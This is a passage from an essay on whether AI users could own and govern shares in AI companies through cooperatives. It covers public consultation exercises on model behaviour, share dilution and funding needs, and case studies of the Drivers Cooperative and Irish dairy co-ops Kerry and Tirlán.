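Defenders of user ownership can reply that investors have the same conflict. If the block loses customers, it reduces profits, and investors also bear little of the damage from removing it. Some investors may be more cautious than users, because a disaster could bring lawsuits and strict regulation that destroy the value of their shares. A pension fund with small stakes in every large company would also lose money if hackers attacked the others. But a venture capitalist with most of a fund in one AI company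 has a strong reason to risk removing the block.

This reply answers the charge that users are unusually selfish, but it doesn't show that they would be a good check on investors. Users and investors want opposite things on price, so a cooperative that held shares would oppose investors when nobody else did. But both groups may prefer fewer of the safeguards that annoy customers, and the cooperative's 10% would then add votes to the side that was already winning.

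### Ways to protect people outside the cooperative

A company could assign safety decisions to someone other than the cooperative's members. OpenAI already requires its directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety questions. A cooperative's bylaws could allow it to use its shares to support stronger safeguards but never to weaken them. Users could still press for lower prices or better privacy without putting other people at risk.

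Somebody would have to decide which questions were about safety. Almost any change to a model could affect safety, including a longer memory or a lower price that attracted more users. If the company's board decided, it could remove an awkward proposal from the ballot by calling it a safety matter. Nationwide's members had a similar problem, because their right to vote depended on their board's opinion of the purchase. An outside arbitrator would be more credible, but slower.

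Another option is to give the public seats on the cooperative's board. A cooperative with nine directors might let its members elect six and reserve three seats for people who represent workers, schools or victims of fraud. Those three would lose any vote on which the six agreed, so they would need a veto over a few decisions, such as supporting the release of a model that had failed a safety test. It isn't obvious who should choose the public directors. If the members did, the public directors would need to please the voters they were supposed to restrain.

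A randomly chosen assembly avoids elections. The organizers invite people by lottery, adjust the group to resemble the population, and pay its members to hear from experts and discuss the question for several days. Ireland used an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair to consider its abortion law before the 2018 referendum. Most people decline the invitation, so the sample is never perfectly random, and whoever picks the experts has a good deal of influence. But an assembly includes people who would never join an AI cooperative, and it gives each of them a much stronger reason to study the question than an ordinary cooperative member with one vote in a million has.

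Facebook's parent company, Meta, tried something like this a decade after the user votes ended. In late 2022, it worked with researchers at Stanford to bring together over 6,000 people from 32 countries for online discussions about bullying in virtual reality, though Meta kept the final decision. The group was far smaller than the 668,872 people who voted in 2012, but it was probably a better guide to what a billion users thought, because the organizers had selected its members to be representative instead of relying on whoever turned up.

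### Consultation on how models behave

AI developers have also preferred consultation to binding votes. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. The participants were chosen to resemble the population in age, income and other respects. The project was called Collective Constitutional AI because Anthropic trains its models on a written list of principles it calls a constitution.

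Participants used Polis, an online tool where people submit short statements and vote on whether they agree with those written by others. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, kept those that drew wide support, and turned them into a constitution. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in the constitution Anthropic had written. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people.

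Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models performed about equally well at language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in tests covering nine social categories. This was evidence that ordinary people can write rules that a developer can use to train a model. Anthropic learned less about how to settle disputes, because the method left out statements that divided the participants.

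Anthropic had no obligation to use the results in its products, and nobody outside the company could require it to. Anthropic later added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

OpenAI ran a more international exercise, which it described in *Collective alignment* (2025). It asked over 1,000 people from various countries to rank several possible answers to difficult questions and explain their rankings. It then compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The two mostly agreed. OpenAI drafted changes based on the disagreements, then adopted some and postponed or rejected others.

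Ranking answers is easier than voting on a policy document, and the explanations can show why people disagree. But the participants saw only the questions OpenAI had selected, so a user worried about the price of ChatGPT or the timing of its next release could not raise the issue. Facebook's users had more control of the agenda because they could force a vote by leaving 7,000 comments.

The four exercises combined these features in different ways:

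| | Who took part | What they did | What the organization had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Facebook, December 2012** | 668,872 users who chose to vote | Chose between two sets of policies | Nothing, because turnout was below 30% |
| **Anthropic, 2023** | About 1,000 US adults | Wrote statements and voted on them | Nothing |
| **OpenAI, 2025** | Over 1,000 people in several countries | Ranked answers and gave reasons | Nothing |
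| **REI, 2025** | Members who chose to vote | Voted for or against three nominees | Leave the seats empty until the board filled them |

REI's members asked a much simpler question than the AI developers did, but only the answer to the members' question was binding. Consultation is better suited to the details of a model's behavior, where a developer needs reasons and examples more than a vote count. It is a poor way to stop a company from doing something profitable, because the company can ignore the responses.

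A user cooperative that owns shares could adopt bylaws requiring it to convene a randomly chosen assembly, including non-users, whenever a safety question comes to a shareholder vote, and to vote its shares as the assembly decides. Members would still vote on price and privacy themselves. A cooperative with 10% of the company would still lose most shareholder votes on safety, and most decisions about a model never reach shareholders. To give the assembly real power, the founders would have to write it into the company's charter, for example by requiring the assembly's consent before the company weakens a listed safeguard.

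## Whether member ownership survives the need for capital

Even a cooperative with good voting rules can lose influence if the AI company it partly owns keeps selling new shares. Suppose the cooperative starts with 10% of the company, and in each of three funding rounds the company sells new shares equal to 20% of the enlarged total. Each round reduces existing owners' percentages by a fifth, so the cooperative's 10% falls to 8%, then 6.4%, then 5.12%.

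To keep its 10% stake, the cooperative would have to buy a tenth of the new shares in every funding round. If the first round raised $1 billion, that would cost $100 million, or $100 from each of a million members. If the next two rounds raised $3 billion and $10 billion, the total for all three would be $1,400 a member.

In the $1 billion round, investors value the company at $4 billion before their investment and $5 billion after it. If the cooperative buys nothing, its stake falls from 10% to 8% but is still worth $400 million. If the price is fair, members who care only about money can therefore ignore the dilution, so members who want to preserve the cooperative's influence have to persuade them to help pay for new shares.

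### Ways to protect a small stake

Venture investors often have anti-dilution terms, but these usually protect them against a falling share price. If they paid $40 a share and the company later sells shares at $20, they can convert their preferred shares into a larger number of common ones. This wouldn't help a cooperative while the company was doing well. The cooperative would need a stronger term that required the company to give it enough free shares in each funding round to keep its stake at 10%.

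In the $1 billion round, those free shares would be worth roughly $100 million, at the other owners' expense. If every new investor still insisted on 20%, the founders and early investors, who started with 90%, would have about 42% after three rounds instead of 46%. The promise would also dilute later investors, so they would probably offer less for their shares or ask the company to cancel the promise.

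A warrant for a set number of shares is less open-ended. In the earlier example of a company with 100 million shares, the cooperative would need about 10.6 million more shares to get back to 10% after the three rounds. With warrants at $1 a share, it could buy them for about $11 a member, even if investors were paying $40 a share. But investors usually count warrants as existing shares when deciding what to pay, so the founders bear the cost early. A fourth round would dilute the cooperative again unless it had more warrants.

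The company could instead give the cooperative a share class with a fixed 10% of the vote, much as Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the general vote through one share. After three funding rounds, the cooperative would receive 5.12% of any dividends but still hold 10% of the votes. Investors may object that the cooperative's voting power no longer reflects the money it has at risk.

A veto over a sale of the company works as well with 1% of the shares as with 10%, and costs the cooperative nothing to keep. Investors have a good reason to resist it, because a cooperative with a tiny stake would lose little by blocking a sale that would repay them. When the company urgently needs money, they may demand that the cooperative give up its veto. If the cooperative refused, the company could go bankrupt, and the veto would then be of little use.

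Kerry Co-op, which belongs to Irish dairy farmers, had a rule that it must own at least 51% of Kerry Group, the listed food company it had created. According to The Irish Times' *Co op to cut stake in Kerry Group to 39%*, this limited how many shares Kerry Group could sell. When Kerry Group bought DCA in 1994 for over £250 million, it raised only £25 million from new shares and borrowed most of the rest. It later considered buying other food ingredients businesses but decided against it because it couldn't pay with shares. A fixed block of votes or a veto wouldn't have caused this problem, so investors might accept either more readily than a guaranteed percentage of the shares.

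### What the leading developers need

Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from its stock-market listing, including the extra shares its underwriters bought (Anthropic 2026). It raised another $26 billion by selling nonvoting shares to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. A cooperative that owned 10% would have needed about $11.8 billion to keep that percentage, or $11,800 from each of a million members.

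If the shareholder had bought no new shares, its stake would have fallen only to about 9%, because Anthropic was valuable enough to raise all this money by selling around a tenth of itself. Shares promised to employees and others could dilute a cooperative more. At the offering price, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion without stock options and restricted stock and $1.5 trillion with them, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. If all of those became shares, a 10% stake would shrink to about 7.3%. A right to buy into funding rounds might not prevent this, since such rights often exclude shares for staff, as U.S. Premium Beef's does.

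Anthropic doesn't need all this money to cover its current losses. In the third quarter of 2026, it had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Its net loss was $23.29 billion, but Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that most of its net loss for the year so far came from accounting changes, mainly in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares.

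Anthropic's future computing bills help explain why it needs capital. It has promised to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and $69.8 billion of that falls due in the year after September 30. By the end of October, its sales were running at $81 billion a year. Sales at that rate might cover the $69.8 billion, but Anthropic would still owe the money if its customers left. If a cooperative became a part-owner now and wanted the company to grow more slowly, much of the spending would already be fixed by contract.

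OpenAI depends more on investors. Its revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). Its operating loss was about $13.5 billion, including stock-based pay (Exame, *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões*, 2026). It has computing commitments of around $750 billion by the end of the decade (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, 2026). It had over $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, so it is not about to run out of money.

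Exame also reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion earlier in 2026 and was struggling in December to complete a further round of up to $20 billion. A cooperative that owned 10% would have had to invest $12.2 billion in the larger round to keep its share. That is about $122 for each of OpenAI's nearly 100 million paying users, or six months of a $20 subscription. Users as a group could probably afford it, but almost all of them would have to join. Under ordinary cooperative rules, a member who left might get back no more than the $122.

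A cooperative that owns a tenth of a company could maintain that share much more easily in the first funding rounds, when a tenth of a $5 million round costs $500,000. Its stake can also shrink fastest in those rounds, because a young company may sell a fifth of itself for a few million dollars. But the company has few users then, and they have little reason to believe their shares will ever matter.

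### The Drivers Cooperative runs short

New York's Drivers Cooperative, a ride-hailing service owned by its drivers, needed far less money than an AI lab and still didn't have enough. *The Blown Head Gasket Effect* (Tortorici, 2026) draws on three months of fieldwork in the city and 16 interviews with drivers, staff, founders and others. The cooperative launched publicly in 2021. It raised $300,000 from foundations sympathetic to cooperatives and $1.6 million through crowdfunding. Documented's *The Rise and Fall of NYC's Driver-Owned Ride-Share* gives a higher figure, $3 million from organizations and over 1,000 individual investors.

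The cooperative's revenue rose twelvefold in 2022, to $6.1 million, and its drivers completed 165,000 trips. By the summer of 2024, revenue was down about 60%. The cooperative had publicized a figure of 12,000 drivers, but only about 100 were working for it, half of them part-time or occasionally. They mostly drove passengers for a public transport program, using another company's software.

The cooperative spent $600,000 on its own app in 2022 alone, mainly from grants, but the app had serious bugs. Engineers in New York charged $150 to $200 an hour, while drivers earned perhaps $20 to $40. In late 2023, a driver warned colleagues that the app cost nearly $50,000 a month, which was about all the money left after the cooperative paid its drivers. When Tortorici arrived in New York in April 2024, he couldn't book a ride from the airport because the cooperative had stopped paying for a Google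 service that the app needed.

The cooperative's democracy also deteriorated. It held monthly assemblies in its early days, but the board that members elected in 2023 was largely inactive by the following summer. Erik Forman, the former president, left the board in October 2023 and kept working on the app with engineers through a new company. They fixed many of its bugs and offered it to drivers in other cities. Members in New York had paid for an app they no longer used. The contract Wiener recommends, which guarantees a cooperative access to the code, might have made it easier for those members to return to the app.

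Tortorici identifies three main causes of the split between the cooperative and its app. Capital was short, managers had ambitious political goals while many drivers mainly wanted better pay, and democratic decisions took time in a market that rewarded speed. He thinks the cost of the app was decisive in this case but declines to say whether outside pressures or internal mistakes matter more in general.

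Lack of money explains some of these failures fairly directly, such as the unpaid Google bill and the difficulty of keeping skilled engineers. It explains the inactive board less well. Some drivers also thought the cooperative had overpaid its developers. If they were right, more capital might only have delayed the crisis. The cooperative still survived. It elected a new board in September 2024 and was using its app again a year later.

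### Irish farmers vote to take their shares

Irish dairy farmers held many valuable shares but repeatedly voted to give up the control that came with them. In 1986, Kerry Co-op's members agreed to bring in outside investors and created Kerry Group. The co-op received 90 million shares, or 80% of the company, according to the Irish Farmers Journal's *Building the Kingdom*. The shares first sold for the equivalent of €0.83 and cost €94 by January 2025.

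The co-op lost control partly through dilution and partly because it passed shares to its members. During the first decade, Kerry Group issued new shares and the co-op's stake fell to 52%, although it still had about 85 million shares. The company issued relatively few after that. By the time the co-op's stake was down to 13.7%, it had passed 64.5 million shares to its members. Kerry Group then had roughly 177 million shares in total, so the co-op's original 90 million would still have been about half the company.

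Kerry Co-op's members voted on the main steps in reducing its stake. In the mid-1990s, they agreed by 1,457 votes to 375 to let it fall below 51%, The Irish Times reported. The proposal to go below 20% got 80% support, according to the Irish Examiner's *Kerry Co-op shareholders agree by 80% majority to ownership changes*. In December 2024, members voted to give up the rest.

The members of Tirlán, another Irish farmers' cooperative, made a similar choice. Tirlán owned 28.9% of Glanbia, a listed company, and its rules prevented its board from reducing the stake below 17%. In October 2024, over 80% of voting members voted to remove that minimum, according to Agriland's *Tirlán confirms €173 million share spin-out to 11,000 members*.

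| Vote | What members agreed to | Support | What they received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerry, mid-1990s | A stake below 51% | About 80% | Shares worth about £21,600 each on average |
| Kerry, later | A stake below 20% | 80% | Shares worth €290 million in total |
| Kerry, December 2024 | No remaining stake | 82% | Shares worth over €1.5 billion in total |
| Tirlán, October 2024 | No minimum stake in Glanbia | Over 80% | Shares worth €173 million in total |

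### Why members wanted the shares

For years, Kerry's members sold their co-op shares on an informal "grey market" at a large discount. Irish Farmers Journal calculated that each co-op share was backed by about €400 of Kerry Group shares at a time when buyers had paid at most about €200. The co-op later let members cash in their shares for much more, €619.50 each in the first round, but Irish Farmers Journal notes that the tax treatment didn't suit people with very large holdings. If the co-op handed over Kerry Group shares instead, members could sell them at the full market price whenever they chose. Members also got much more this way than from dividends, since over ten years the co-op distributed shares worth close to €1 billion, while Kerry Group paid it about €100 million in dividends.

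Many members no longer had much interest in the price of milk. By the end, most of Kerry Co-op's shares belonged to people who didn't supply milk, and some lived as far away as Australia and Japan. The Irish Farmers Journal repeats a common saying that one child gets the farm while the others get the shares. A child who gets only shares gains nothing from a higher milk price, and may lose if it reduces Kerry Group's profits.

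Tirlán's board emphasized risk, arguing in its *Information Brochure SGM 2024* (2024) that the cooperative had too much of its wealth in one company. A fall in the share price soon supported this argument. The brochure valued the planned distribution at about €239 million, but the shares were worth only €173 million when members received them in May 2025. Selling quickly was risky too, because the price later rose. Thirteen months after the distribution, Tirlán sold another 12 million shares at €21.47 each, up from €11.51 in May 2025.

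The farmers' influence shrank with their stakes. Tirlán had three seats on Glanbia's board at the start of 2026. It lost one in April, after its stake fell to 17.9% (Tirlán (2026)), and another in August, after a further sale reduced the stake to 13.2% (Agriland's *Tirlán confirms change to representation on Glanbia board* (2026)). A board seat that doesn't depend on the size of the stake would have prevented this.

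Before the co-op's stake in Kerry Group fell below 20%, the company's chief executive, Stan McCarthy, gave its farmers a commitment on the milk price, which they hoped would replace some of their influence. The two sides then argued for years about whether he had promised "a leading milk price" or "the leading milk price", according to Irish Farmers Journal. An arbitrator eventually gave some support to the co-op's view that Kerry had to match the best price any Irish co-op paid. U.S. Premium Beef's written supply agreement was much clearer. Users who give up their votes in an AI company in return for cheap access would be safer getting the price formula in writing first.

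### Whether members prefer cash to control

Both cooperatives also used some of their shares to take control of processing businesses, so it would be too simple to conclude that members prefer cash to control. In the 2024 deal, Kerry Co-op gave 85% of its remaining Kerry Group shares to members and put the other 15% towards buying 70% of Kerry Dairy Ireland, which processes their milk (Kerry Co-op). It has an option to buy the rest. Tirlán borrowed €250 million against its Glanbia shares in 2022 to take full ownership of its own processing business, and later sold 17 million of the shares to help repay the debt (Tirlán (2025)).

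The farmers gave up their influence over international food companies and gained more control over the businesses that buy what they produce. An AI cooperative could do something similar. If the members in the earlier example were tired of losing shareholder votes, they could sell the cooperative's 10 million shares, worth $500 million at $50 each, and use the money to rent computing power and run open-weights models themselves.

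I expect AI users would be more tempted than farmers to take the cash, because a chatbot subscriber can switch providers in minutes, while a dairy farmer may depend on the same processor for decades. The subscriber would be choosing between $500 and one vote in a million. Members planning to leave would have a particularly strong reason to vote for a distribution first, since they might otherwise get back only what they had paid in.

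Members do at least vote when a lot of money is at stake. In December 2024, 2,391 of about 5,600 eligible members attended Kerry's meeting. This 43% turnout was roughly ten times Nationwide's, but the average payout ranged from about €89,000 to €189,000, depending on the class of share (Irish Farmers Journal (2025)).

A cooperative could try to protect its stake by requiring a large majority vote to approve a sale. Kerry's members had to approve the change in the mid-1990s by 75% at two separate meetings, and they did. A rule that members couldn't change on their own, such as one requiring an outside trustee's consent, would be stronger. But the trustee could then stop members from doing what most of them wanted with their own property, which seems inconsistent with democratic control.

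### Ways to manage with less money

Advocates of cooperative AI suggest that cooperatives could raise capital by admitting investors as members or seeking public money, or need less of it by building smaller models or buying AI services together. The sums involved have been small so far. *Un'alternativa al capitalismo digitale?* (Tortorici, 2026) reports a survey of 27 active platform cooperatives, which found that access to finance was their biggest problem. Fourteen had received no more than $100,000 in investment since they were founded, and only three had received over $1 million.

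Investor-members could help a cooperative that needs a few million dollars. Zest AI raised far more than that, but its outside investors put their money into the company itself. No AI cooperative appears to have raised anything close to that from investors who joined as members.

Public money has worked at a larger scale than crowdfunding. READ-COOP's technology was developed with €10.6 million of European funding, but that would cover less than two hours of Anthropic's computing commitments for the coming year, which average about $8 million an hour. Governments can afford much more, as Switzerland showed with Apertus, but Apertus belongs to public institutions rather than a cooperative of its users.

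The most convincing reply to the capital problem is to build smaller, specialized models. READ-COOP trains its own and supports itself mainly by selling its service, Transkribus, which has processed 90 million images. In his slides, Tortorici asks whether it is an exception or a niche, and whether it will last. The same approach might work for other groups that own unusual data and need one task done well, such as hospitals with medical records. It wouldn't give users of a general chatbot much control over the models they use now.

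Buying together requires the least capital, since the cooperative doesn't need to own shares or train anything. The Inference Cooperative already does this, though it had only about 50 members after its first month. Financial Express reports that around 250 of Anthropic's customers each brought in at least $10 million over a year. A cooperative would need about 83,000 members, each spending $10 a month, to join that group. At that size it might get a discount or stronger privacy terms, but it would provide only about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue, so it could hardly expect to influence how the company trains Claude.
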